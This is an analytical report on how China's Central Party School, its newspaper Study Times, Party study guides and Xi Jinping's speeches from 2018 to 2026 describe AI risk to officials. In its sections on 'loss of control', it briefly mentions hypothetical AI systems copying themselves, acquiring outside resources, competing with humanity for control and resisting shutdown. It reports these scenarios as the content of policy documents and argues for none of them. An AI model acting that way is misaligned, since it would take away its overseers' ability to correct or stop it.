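# How China's Central Party School explains AI risk to officials

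## The Central Party School, Study Times and how officials are taught

The Central Party School in Beijing is the Chinese Communist Party's highest school for training officials. The Party founded it in 1933, closed it during the Long March, the civil war and the Cultural Revolution, and reopened it in 1977. Mao Zedong, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping all headed it, Xi from 2007 until he became the Party's leader in 2012. Its president since June 2026 has been Cai Qi, who ranks fifth in the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party.

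The Central Party School's students are cadres, the Party's word for the officials it manages and trains in its own organization, the state, state companies and public institutions. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that leading cadres at every level must "assiduously study the leading edge of science and technology" and grasp how AI develops. The English is from *Translation* (2018) by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Officials have since learned about the dangers of AI partly through the School, its newspaper *Study Times* (学习时报), the lower Party schools and their own offices' reading packets.

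### Who attends and what they study

The Party's top leaders revised its regulations for Party schools in July 2025, and the Central Committee issued them on 3 August (full text in Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). Under these rules, the Central Party School trains officials whom the central leadership manages directly, officials at department and bureau level, and county Party secretaries. County secretaries attend for at least three weeks, and the more senior officials usually attend for at least two months. Rising young and middle-aged officials attend for at least four months.

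Officials also attend special seminars of a few days, held after a Party congress or a Central Committee plenum. One in January 2026 brought provincial and ministerial leaders to the School for four days. According to the Xinhua report in Qingdao Daily (2026), Xi gave the opening speech, the students discussed it in groups, and ten of them spoke at the close.

In March 2018 the Party merged the National Academy of Governance into the Central Party School and kept both names, so scholars there give their affiliation as "Central Party School (National Academy of Governance)". Provinces, prefectures and counties also have Party schools, around 3,000 in all. Each belongs to the Party committee at its own level rather than to the Central Party School, and a senior member of that committee usually serves as its president. The Central Party School guides the courses and textbooks of these schools,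 so its materials reach beyond Beijing, but county schools may not teach everything that its own lectures cover.

Most of the teaching is political. At prefecture level and above, Party theory and "Party character" (loyalty, discipline, Party history and the like) must fill at least 70% of class hours each term. The remaining hours go to job skills, which include preventing and defusing risks. AI can therefore be taught as a job skill or as part of Xi's thought, with much more class time available for the second. Party committees also count training towards promotion, and the schools report on each student to the personnel departments, so officials have good reason to learn the approved answer.

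In a December 2015 speech to a national conference on Party schools (*习近平在全国党校工作会议上的讲话*), Xi stated the principle as 党校姓党, "the Party school's surname is Party."

Officials also study on the job. The Chinese Communist Party's *中国共产党党委（党组）理论学习中心组学习规则* (2017), a set of rules for study groups, requires the leaders of every Party committee to study theory together, focusing on Xi's speeches.

### Study Times and its authors

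The School launched *Study Times* in September 1999 and now publishes it three times a week. It also has an academic journal, the *Journal of the Party School of the Central Committee of the C.P.C*, which dates from 1997 according to Oriprobe's catalogue.

The masthead of *Study Times* used to describe it as the only newspaper in the Party devoted to study, meant mainly for officials and intellectuals. That description appears above Hsiung (2016), *传统文化是独特战略资源* ("Traditional Culture Is a Unique Strategic Resource"), an extract from a book about Xi edited by an American scholar. School staff, serving officials and outside academics all write for the paper. The *Original Source* page on the newspaper from CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists one article by Qu Qingshan, among the Party's top theorists, and another by Xiang Haoyu, a think-tank research fellow.

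None of these people makes policy by publishing an article. Michael Swaine, who studies Chinese foreign policy, grades Chinese statements by how much official backing they have. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) summarizes his work as giving pieces by individual scholars or Party members less authority than commentary that a committee produces or approves. Swaine at first treated the "Zhong Sheng" column in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, as quasi-authoritative. The pen name sounds like "voice of China", but in a later paper he moved the column down to the upper end of the non-authoritative group. A professor's article in *Study Times* is unlikely to rank higher than that column.

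Still, editors at the School cannot say whatever they like. Deng Yuwen, an editor at *Study Times*, lost his post in 2013 after arguing in the *Financial Times* that China should abandon North Korea. An article on AI risk in *Study Times* is decent evidence that its editors thought the view fit for officials to read when it ran, but poor evidence that the Politburo holds that view.

### Ranks of authority

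Swaine had foreign policy statements in mind, but his reasoning extends to the material that officials study. In rough order of authority:

| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Xi, usually through a Xinhua summary | The line that lower texts must follow |
| Central document | The Party's central bodies or the government | Decisions that bind officials |
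| Official study guide | Officials close to the drafting of a central document | How the leadership wants officials to understand it |
| Signed commentary | The author, with an editor's consent | A view that fits the line, sometimes with additions |
| Academic article | The scholar and the journal | What a researcher can argue in print |
| Classroom handout | A school or an office's Party committee | What a particular group of officials had to read |

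A study guide (辅导读本) is a book that explains a new central document to officials point by point. Handouts have almost no authority of their own, but their contents often come directly from top leaders. The Party committee of the Fujian Medical Products Administration, the provincial drug regulator, compiled a handout called *理论学习参考* ("Theory Study Reference") in May 2025. Each of its seven items is a text by Xi or a report of what he said.

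Writers have more freedom in academic articles. Weng (2025), then a doctoral student at the School, warned of an AI "Chernobyl accident" in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance"). The official summaries of Xi's 2018 and 2025 Politburo sessions on AI contain no such image. Weng still started from "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), the Party's term for planning that starts from the worst outcome and works to prevent it.

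### How a set phrase moves down

"Bottom-line thinking" is a *tifa* (提法), an officially approved phrase that lower-ranking texts repeat exactly. China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012) translates *tifa* as "watchwords" and stresses that the Party uses them deliberately. According to RAND's *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, Party leaders claim these phrases are scientifically accurate, so they believe a paraphrase changes the meaning. Officials show loyalty by repeating the phrases word for word in public, a practice called *biaotai* (表态).

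The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”*, drawing on conversations with editors, explains that every line in an official newspaper needs a "source", ideally a leader's published speech. Some editors write articles by putting together lines from leaders.

The set phrase that matters most for AI is "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), which describes how AI should be. Xi used it at the Politburo session of October 2018 and again at the next session on AI, on 25 April 2025. Xinhua published its summary on 26 April, and Guiyang Evening News (2025) printed the phrase the next day. In its May study guide, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) made the report of the session required reading for staff and students and listed some commentaries as optional, including one by Gao Wen, the computer scientist who had lectured to the Politburo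 at the 2018 session. By 27 May the report was in the Fujian drug regulator's packet. The phrase also reached technical documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a Chinese framework of AI risks and countermeasures from the same year, says that the technology must evolve in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" manner.

So a count of how often officials use the phrase would mainly measure how well the system transmits words. The material an author puts next to it is more interesting. *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to Keep a Firm Grip on the Initiative in AI Governance"), Zhang's commentary in the *Global Times*, quotes Xi's remark at the April session that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, and calls it fundamental guidance. It then adds a list of dangers that is not in Xinhua's summary of the session: algorithmic bias, misuse of data, privacy leaks, deepfakes, lost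 jobs, ethical lapses "and even" technology out of control.

### Safety, security and the national security doctrine

The first word of the set phrase, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" and "security", so English translators have to choose between them. In DigiChina's translation of the 2018 session, Xi asks for AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable". *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, renders the same Chinese phrase from the 2025 session as "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". The context may explain the difference, since in 2018 Xi had just mentioned national security, and in 2025 he had just called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

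An English reader who saw only one of the two versions could easily misread it, taking "secure" to be about spies and hackers or "safe" to be about malfunction. The ambiguity can hide concerns that English speakers would call AI safety. For example, a Chinese think tank's "AI Security White Paper", as excerpted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), begins its account of AI's "security implications" with public concern about the technology, from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

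The word "security" reflects a doctrine Xi set out in 2014, the Comprehensive National Security Concept (总体国家安全观). It treats politics, the economy, technology and many other fields as parts of national security, and political security, above all the Party's hold on power, as the foundation. For an official trained in this doctrine, a forged video, a data leak and a failing AI system are all national security matters, and therefore already the Party's business. The Xinhua report on the January 2026 seminar moves directly from the hazards of AI to this doctrine. It also quotes Xi recalling that security was his main topic at the first such seminar after the 2012 Party congress.

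### Two senses of "loss of control"

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is used often, but Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, found no established definition of it for AI in the Chinese literature. He examined the term in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In ordinary Chinese, the word means the opposite of control. Li writes that it can mean either that a system stops working according to its rules or to what people intend, or that people lose the ability to direct and manage it.

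A system can be out of control in one of these senses but not the other. A trading program that starts placing absurd orders is out of control because it is misbehaving, even if an operator can switch it off within seconds. Conversely, a system may do what its designers wanted and still be out of control because nobody can switch it off. Li's proposed definition covers both cases by counting an AI system as out of control if it fails to operate in line with human goals or if humans cannot effectively oversee and intervene in its operation.

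Li took as a reference point a passage in the Governance Framework 2.0 that is far more dramatic than either half of that definition. The passage does not rule out a sudden leap in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. The glossary entry is also broad enough to cover the framework's passage on "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger there is that state controls fail and terrorists could learn from an AI model how to build such weapons. When *shikong* appears in a list of risks without explanation, it could mean any of these things.

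"Controllable" can mislead too. In the April 2025 session, Xi also called for an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) base of AI hardware and software. That phrase concerns advanced chips and China's independence from foreign suppliers, not whether people can control an AI system.

### Order, quotation marks and silence

Because so much of the wording in these texts is borrowed, much of the information is in small features such as the order of risks. Authors tend to open with familiar harms such as false information or stolen data, and loss of control, where it appears, often comes at the end. Zhang and the Xinhua reporters of January 2026 both introduce it with a word for "and even" (乃至 in one case, 甚至 in the other), which marks it as the extreme case, so last place does not have to mean least important. Whether an author then gives it a paragraph or moves on is a better guide to how seriously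 officials are meant to take it.

Quotation marks also matter. In the January 2026 report, Xi's comparison of AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet is in quotation marks, but the sentence on loss of control that follows is not. That sentence may be a paraphrase of Xi or the reporters' own transition. An official will probably read it as Xi's view either way, but it is weaker evidence of what he said. A mention of loss of control also doesn't make clear whether the author imagines AI acting on its own, unless the text describes the system doing something, such as copying itself or resisting a shutdown.

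The absence of a term is the hardest evidence to interpret. The summary of the April 2025 session does not contain "loss of control" (*shikong*), so an office that reprints the summary will give its officials a packet without the term, whatever the compilers think. RAND's analysts do draw inferences from missing words, but their method depends on a set phrase that everyone is expected to repeat, and *shikong* has no agreed meaning. Much of what lecturers tell a class also never reaches print. An omission is stronger evidence in an official study guide that goes through a passage on AI risk point by point, because its writers had both the opportunity and the space to mention loss of control.

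## Xi Jinping's statements on AI risk and how their wording changed

Xi's remarks on the dangers of AI are short, and most appear in texts about economic growth. Officials and commentators repeatedly cite the same few passages, the earliest from September 2018 and the most detailed from July 2026. Over those eight years, Xi's wording changed from "potential risks" to "loss of control", while the measures he called for changed much less.

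### Potential risks in 2018

Xi sent a letter to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2018. According to Xinhua's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018) ("Xi Jinping Sends Congratulations on the Opening of the 2018 World AI Conference"), he wrote that AI had raised new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and governance, and that countries should discuss them together. The wording was mild, since the Chinese word for "issues", 课题, is also the ordinary word for a research topic.

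Six weeks later the Politburo held its first study session on AI. Most of Xi's speech, as translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), was about basic research, industry and the use of AI in schools, hospitals and policing. He mentioned risk in a few lines near the end, where he told officials to prevent "potential risks", protect the people's interests and national security, and make sure AI was safe, reliable and controllable. He also called for research on AI's legal, ethical and social problems, followed by laws. He described no particular danger, and earlier in the speech he listed "autonomous operation" among AI's new characteristics, next to deep learning and human-machine cooperation, without suggesting it might be a problem.

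### Generative AI in 2024 and "unprecedented" risks in 2025

In a single sentence on 28 October 2024, Xi said the Party must balance development and security when faced with new technologies such as generative AI. The website of *Dangjian*, a magazine under the Party's Central Propaganda Department, included the sentence in a July 2026 collection of his sayings on AI.

The Politburo session that day was about building a strong culture by 2035, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for continuously developing socialist culture with Chinese characteristics* (2024). Just before the remark, Xi was discussing how information technology could modernize cultural production. Elsewhere in the speech, Xi (2025) discussed heritage sites and the success of Chinese online games abroad. In this context, *anquan* probably refers to ideological security, meaning the protection of the Party's doctrine and its hold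 on public opinion, so the remark is weak evidence of any worry about AI systems themselves.

The Politburo's study session of 25 April 2025 was its second on AI, although it holds study sessions roughly every six weeks, according to the translator's notes at CSET. Xi said at the session that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks and challenges. The Chinese adjectives differ slightly, with 前所未有 ("never existed before") for the opportunities and 前所未遇 ("never encountered before") for the risks. He asked officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, and to build a system for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The aim was still AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable".

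CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* sets the Chinese summary beside an English translation. All of Xi's statements on risk are in one of the summary's eight paragraphs, which makes up about a tenth of the text. The others are about self-reliance, industrial uses, data, funding, talent and help for poorer countries. Xi named high-end chips and basic software as technologies that China has to master, but he named no risk as precisely.

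That September he sent a letter to an industry fair, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in English as *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to the World Smart Industry Expo 2025* (2025). In the passage included in the *Dangjian* collection, he calls AI an international public good and discusses only cooperation and industry.

### Two speeches in January 2026

Xi's statement most closely tied to the Central Party School is his speech there on 20 January 2026, at the seminar for provincial and ministerial leaders. The other six members of the Politburo Standing Committee attended, according to Xinhua's report on the opening. On 30 April *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published the text of the speech, which contains one sentence on AI.

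In that sentence Xi says that a technological revolution, with AI as its leading example, is creating new ways of producing, living, learning and working. He says it has helped development in many respects but has also brought "some latent hidden dangers" (一些潜在隐患), so officials must get better at using the opportunities and avoiding the risks. His next example of a changing situation is China's shrinking and ageing population. Later he tells officials to apply the Comprehensive National Security Concept, but he does not mention AI there.

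The Xinhua report on the seminar mentioned loss of control and quoted the steam-engine comparison, but neither appears in the speech published in *Qiushi*. Either *Qiushi* shortened the speech or the reporters were quoting Xi from another occasion. He may well have said more about AI at the seminar, but in the version that officials can study and cite, he warns only of "latent hidden dangers".

Ten days later Xi spoke to the Politburo about "future industries", which include quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines). *Qiushi* later published this speech too, as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026). It is mostly about how to develop these industries, but near the end of the Chinese text Xi repeats word for word the April 2025 language on a monitoring, warning and response system. He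 then lists the "new types of risk" the system should deal with, putting technology out of control (技术失控) first, ahead of ethical lapses and misuse of data.

He was talking about new technologies in general, not AI specifically, but his remarks show how much Xinhua's summaries can omit. The summary published the next day, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, has only the phrase "guard against related risks". Anyone relying on it would have concluded that Xi had not mentioned loss of control. The April 2025 summary may have lost similar detail, so its omissions are weak evidence of what Xi did not say.

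### The Shanghai speech beside the 2025 summary

By July 2026 Xi was saying more about AI risk. In a speech to China's leading scientists on 8 July, he made ethics and safety the last of six points and said that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was becoming more apparent. He called for ethical standards in AI and the life sciences, and repeated his call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

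On 17 July Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. Xinhua released the full text of his speech, so the wording is much firmer evidence than a Politburo summary. The official English version is Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. The Chinese text is in a study packet from Jishou University, whose Party committee took up the speech on 29 July.

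| Subject | Politburo summary, April 2025 | Shanghai speech, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the problem | Unprecedented risks and challenges | "Challenges to governance" |
| What AI should be | Possibly an international public good | A "trusted tool" for humanity |
| Sources of risk | None named | Endogenous and derivative risks, abuse, malicious use |
| Laws | Officials should hurry to write and improve them | All countries should help build them; China keeps improving its own |
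| Machinery | Technology monitoring, early warning, emergency response | The same |
| Goal | "Safe, reliable and controllable" | Always under human control; the set phrase describes China's own practice |
| National security | Not mentioned | Countries should oppose stretching the concept |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Countries should improve measures against it |

On rules, monitoring and emergency response, only the audience changed. In April 2025 Xi was speaking to people who could carry out an order, and he told them to hurry (加紧). In Shanghai he was asking foreign governments to join in, and he said of China only that it was "continuously improving" its rules. He gave no deadline in either text. He also did not specify which agency should monitor for problems or how serious a problem must be before an emergency response begins, so a provincial official could not tell from either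 text when to report one.

**Endogenous and derivative risks** (内生和衍生风险) are, respectively, risks from flaws inside an AI system and risks that arise as its use spreads through society. The official English translation is "inherent and secondary risks". This is probably the most informative addition, because once Xi has said that AI has risks of its own, an official can no longer treat AI safety as purely a matter of catching criminals and rumour-mongers. But Xi did not list the flaws, and the term "endogenous risks" covers both a model that invents facts and one that resists being switched off.

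By calling AI a trusted tool, Xi places it below the people who use it. He does not say who has to trust it or what test it should pass. The description also fits awkwardly with his question a few minutes earlier about how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think.

The new phrase, "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下), requires people to stay in control of a system, while "controllable" means only that they could control it. The new phrase is also harder to confuse with "autonomously controllable", which concerns foreign chips. Xi did not say which people must have control, so a ministry, a company or a home user could each claim to meet the requirement. He also did not say whether a person must approve each decision or only be able to stop the system.

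**Loss of control.** Near the end of the speech, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控). He does not suggest slowing AI down. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls the remark Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. In her contribution to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a second DigiChina forum, she takes it to mean AI systems going wrong. She doubts that it shows concern about alignment as international safety researchers understand it, which is roughly whether an AI's goals match what people want.

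Immediately after discussing human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, report that he was "reiterating" this complaint. Its most likely target is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The statement does not limit the Party at home. Xi mentioned national security and controllable AI in the same sentence in 2018, and Party doctrine defines national security about as broadly as possible. He did not explain how to distinguish a legitimate security measure from an overstretched one.

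When Xi discusses China's own practice, he uses the old phrase 安全、可靠、可控 unchanged, but the official translators wrote "safe, secure and controllable". They translated *anquan* (安全) twice and left out "reliable", which can mislead anyone comparing the texts in English.

Risk was a minor theme even in Xi's Shanghai speech. The second of its four numbered points covers risk and takes up less than a tenth of the speech. Including the paragraph on China's own rules and the line on loss of control brings the share to roughly a seventh. Xi spent more time on growth, open-source AI and the new World AI Cooperation Organization, and he promised developing countries 5,000 training places. Some of the harms he named were of a different kind, such as damage to the diversity of civilizations and a widening gap between rich and poor countries.

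Official media cut the warnings further when they reported the speech. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a short English report, kept human control and the complaint about national security, but dropped the two kinds of risk and loss of control. The *Dangjian* collection put the 2025 and 2026 risk paragraphs next to each other under one heading, as if they were one continuous teaching, and omitted the closing line on loss of control. Three days before the speech, a Xinhua overview of Xi's guidance on AI had mostly covered strategy, innovation and chips. It repeated the line about unprecedented risks and then moved quickly to international cooperation.

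Risk did not become a regular topic in Xi's speeches. In November 2026 he spoke twice at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meetings in Shenzhen and did not warn about AI in either speech. He talked to business leaders about AI models, robots in factories and robot dogs on farms, and he told heads of government that AI and the digital economy were engines of growth.

### Did the 2025 wording signal a new concern?

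Outside readers disagreed about the April 2025 summary almost immediately. An anonymous writer in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, thought the Party's top leaders were listening to scientists concerned about AI safety. The writer pointed out that Xi had never been so forthright about safety, and that the references to early warning and emergency response were more specific than earlier calls for supervision. The language also resembled papers that the China AI Safety and Development Association had handed out at the Paris AI summit that February. One of the association's goals was to set warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

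The argument also drew on the people involved. Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. Zheng Nanning, the 2025 lecturer, had called AI a double-edged sword. Xi had also written a letter of praise to Andrew Yao, a famous computer scientist who takes part in international talks on AI safety.

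This is suggestive, but ChinaTalk also gives good reasons for caution. Party staff choose the lecturer and work on the lecture with him for months, with up to three rehearsals, so that it matches what the leader already wants. If so, Zheng's presence is better evidence of Xi's preferences than of Zheng's influence. Zheng's interests do not suggest that he is an advocate of AI safety either, since one of his long-standing goals for the field is to give machines self-awareness. The writer also concedes that many of the themes were familiar and that the Party's actions would show how serious it was.

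Contributors to DigiChina's forum on the session, *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, edited by Graham Webster, mostly saw continuity. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how closely the summary matched earlier Party messaging, and noted that it did not mention generative AI, large language models, agents or AGI. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, agreed that "unprecedented" was new and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual. But they traced the set phrase to 2018, and found similar monitoring and response mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025. They concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw more of a change, and called the speech Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far.

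Wagner and Zhou have the better case if we consider only the 2025 text, because almost every part of it has an earlier precedent. But their formula seems to understate the change once the Shanghai speech is included. The speech's references to risks inside the system, lasting human control and loss of control are all closer to safety researchers' concerns than anything in the April 2025 summary. ChinaTalk's writer correctly expected the subject to grow.

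Scientists may not have caused the growth. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's 2026 forum, also sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift", but attributes it to China's position in the AI race. In Lu's account, Chinese models were getting close to the best American ones, which made their risks more immediate, and a government that wants to lead on AI abroad has to show that it shares other countries' concerns. This explanation doesn't depend on scientists having influenced Xi, and it is consistent with his giving his strongest warning to an international audience.

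One piece of evidence for the scientists' influence has weakened. Singer thought Xi had borrowed "global public good" from a 2024 statement by an international group of AI safety researchers. ChinaTalk had already objected that Xi said "international" rather than "global", and that he was praising AI's benefits, while the scientists meant preventing its harms. In Shanghai, Xi again used "public goods" to mean what China offers the world, such as help with building AI capacity, not safety.

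Toner's observation has held up better than one might expect. In the Shanghai speech, Xi does not mention language models, AI agents or AGI, and the closest he comes is "thinking machines". But his government is paying attention to them. Around the time of the conference, China's internet regulator released an initiative on governing AI agents. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also in the 2026 forum, expects more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish.

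## Official study guides and question-and-answer books for officials

Xi's remarks on AI risk are too short to tell officials much about what to do, so the Party publishes books to explain its decisions. In July 2024, the Central Committee met for its Third Plenum, on economic and social policy, and issued a long decision. In it, the Party's leaders called for a system to oversee the safety of AI but gave almost no detail. To learn what the system was for, officials had to look in the study guide and the volume of 100 questions and answers (学习辅导百问) that followed.

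### The clause in the Third Plenum decision

The decision fills 37 pages of the packet that Beijing Institute of Technology prepared for its staff that August, but its call for AI oversight is a single clause, 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The official English version is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, suggests a more literal translation, "AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like enforced rules.

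The word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The official translators chose "safety" for the clause, although they had used "security" in some earlier documents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). Zhang and Li (2025), two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, used "security" in the English title of their article on the clause, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*. The choice of English word is therefore poor evidence of what the leaders were worried about.

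Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, finds the clause's position more informative. The drafters put it in the national security part of the decision, in a subsection on "public security governance" that also covers disaster relief and emergency response. It comes after food and drug safety and biosafety, and directly after cybersecurity. Sheehan concludes that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He is confident that they did not mean politically sensitive AI-generated text and images, because the decision deals with those in a separate section.

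It is reasonable to interpret a clause in a Party document by its position, since the drafters choose the order with care. But the topic closest to this clause is cybersecurity, and an official could just as easily take "AI safety" to mean protecting AI systems from hackers. The clause's position is better evidence of how large the danger is than of where it comes from.

In the same subsection, the drafters asked for monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control for biosafety, but only for oversight of AI. When Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to build technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, he was asking for roughly what the decision had already prescribed for biosafety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* fairly describes the plenum's wording as vague next to Xi's, but any official who dealt with biosafety would have been familiar with the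 measures Xi requested.

Commentators complained that the decision as a whole was short on specifics. Even so, China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) took the clause as a sign that AI safety had moved quickly up the Party's agenda. The clause meant that some part of the government had to produce an oversight system, though one clause among hundreds does not prove that the leaders gave the subject much time.

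### The study guide's warning about growth

The study guide is probably the most authoritative explanation of the clause because of its editors. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research, Kwan Yee Ng (2024) says that Xi edited the official study materials with other members of the Politburo Standing Committee. Ng does not say who drafted the passage on AI, so Xi may not have written it, but the leaders put their names to the book, and no *Study Times* article has that endorsement.

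In Concordia AI's summary, the passage's central claim is that development must not sacrifice safety. Officials should therefore strengthen "forward-looking prevention" and "constraint-based guidance". The first means acting before harm occurs, and the second seems to mean steering developers by limiting what they may do. Ng adds that the aim is to reduce the risks as far as possible.

The study guide's warning about growth is its most striking part for a Chinese official, because scholars and policy advisers in China often repeat an older Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. By that logic, a local government that holds back an AI company for safety reasons may be making the country less secure. A cautious official can quote the study guide in reply, but that does not settle the argument. Supporters of almost any project can say they are not sacrificing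 safety, and neither Ng nor Concordia AI reports a test for telling when someone is.

Forward-looking prevention would also require regulators to change what they look for. In 2024, China's AI rules covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services, and regulators mostly used them to protect social stability and data. But the rules already required developers to register their models and assess their safety, and Ng points out that regulators could use the same procedure for other dangers, for instance by having developers check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. An official who took the guide seriously could therefore act without waiting for a new law.

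The guide also supported international work on AI governance. According to Ng, it referred favourably to the European Union's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards. Such references are unusual in a book that explains a Party decision on national security, and they suggest that its writers saw AI safety as at least partly a problem that China shares with its rivals. The reference to the summits is the most revealing, because an official who followed it up would soon have come across the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Those risks were the subject of the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where China signed the declaration.

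Neither Ng nor Concordia AI mentions loss of control over AI when describing the guide. This is weak evidence that the guide omits the subject, because each account is only a sentence or two long and gives the guide's principles, not an ordered list of dangers.

The guide's writers certainly had official language about human control of AI to draw on. The phrase Xi used in Shanghai in 2026, "always under human control", was already several years old. Sheehan found it in ethical norms that an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued in 2021, and again in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi introduced in October 2023. In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang (not the military lawyer of the same name) told the World Economic Forum that human control over AI was a red line. Li sits on the Standing Committee, whose members helped edit the guide.

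### Other explanations of the same clause

Officials could also read several less authoritative explanations, which named different dangers. Sheehan describes an official explainer that accompanied the decision. It listed AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the extreme risks that Western safety researchers discuss. Sheehan does not give its title, so it may be the study guide, the question-and-answer book or something else. If it is the study guide, that book combined a strong general warning with a fairly ordinary list of harms.

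Zhuang Rongwen, the head of China's internet regulator, explained the decision's consequences for cyberspace in an interview with Xinhua on 12 August 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* summarizes his comments on AI in three points. The first two were about developing Chinese models and computing power and encouraging their use. The third was about safety. Zhuang wanted standards for safety testing and emergency response, and the misuses he hoped to prevent were fake information, leaks of personal information and violations of intellectual property.

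This seems to conflict with Sheehan's view that the clause is unrelated to content. Zhuang was discussing everything in the decision that affected the internet, so he may have mixed the AI safety clause with the separate section on online content. But he directs the agency that leads China's regulation of AI. If he reads "AI safety" as mainly about leaks and fakes, his reading will affect companies whatever the drafters intended.

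An opinion article in the *People's Daily*, by contrast, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. Sheehan considers this much closer to the Western discussion of AI safety than the official explainer was. In September a standards committee went further and published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed the risk that AI could become uncontrollable in the future. The framework separated risks inherent in AI from those that come from its use, similar to the "endogenous and derivative risks" in Xi's 2026 speech. However, most of the technical measures it recommended did not address loss of control.

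In this small sample, the texts with the least authority were the most explicit about advanced AI. This is probably because a central decision has to suit every ministry and province, so its drafters have little to gain from naming a danger that experts still dispute. A newspaper contributor or a committee of engineers can be specific with less risk. Readers can therefore infer little from a lack of detail in a leader's text about what the specialists below him are working on.

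### The books of 100 questions

The question-and-answer book to the Third Plenum decision is more practical than the study guide, and it comes from the Party bodies that matter most in an official's working life. According to CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, teams at Study Press and the Party Building Books Publishing Press compiled it together. Study Press belongs to the Central Propaganda Department, which controls the Party's message, and the other publisher belongs to the Central Organization Department, which manages officials' careers.

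Each entry takes a phrase from the decision and explains it in a fixed order. The entry on China's social credit system, for example, quotes the decision, then gives four reasons why the system needs improvement, then lists five measures. An official could turn it into a speech in a few minutes. The compilers have to supply reasons and measures for every entry, which suits policies that the Party already understands but would be harder to do for a danger that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

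AI appears in the entry on new productive forces, the Party's term for growth based on advanced technology. The entry lists AI with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy among the technologies transforming industry. It also warns officials not to neglect traditional industries, which make up more than 80% of Chinese manufacturing, or rush into new ones and create bubbles. Both warnings are about overeager local governments wasting money and causing lopsided development.

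In another entry, on the "resilience and security level" of supply chains, the compilers use *anquan* and "controllable" to mean independence from foreign suppliers. They name integrated circuits and basic software among the products where China must achieve this, and accuse the United States and other Western countries of trying to contain China. An official who had just studied this entry could easily take "safe, reliable and controllable" AI to mean AI that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers.

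CSIS translated only some of the entries, emphasizing technology, military reform, supply chains and social stability. Because this selection reflects the translators' interests, readers can't tell from it whether the full book has an entry on AI oversight or how much space it gives AI overall.

The Party produced another book of this type, *党的二十届四中全会〈建议〉学习辅导百问*, after the Fourth Plenum of October 2025 adopted recommendations for China's 2026–2030 five-year plan. The Party's website for its members offers the book as an audiobook. In January 2026 it was the last of nine items on a reading list in Beijing Institute of Technology's *2026年1月、2月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2026), a packet for Party branch meetings.

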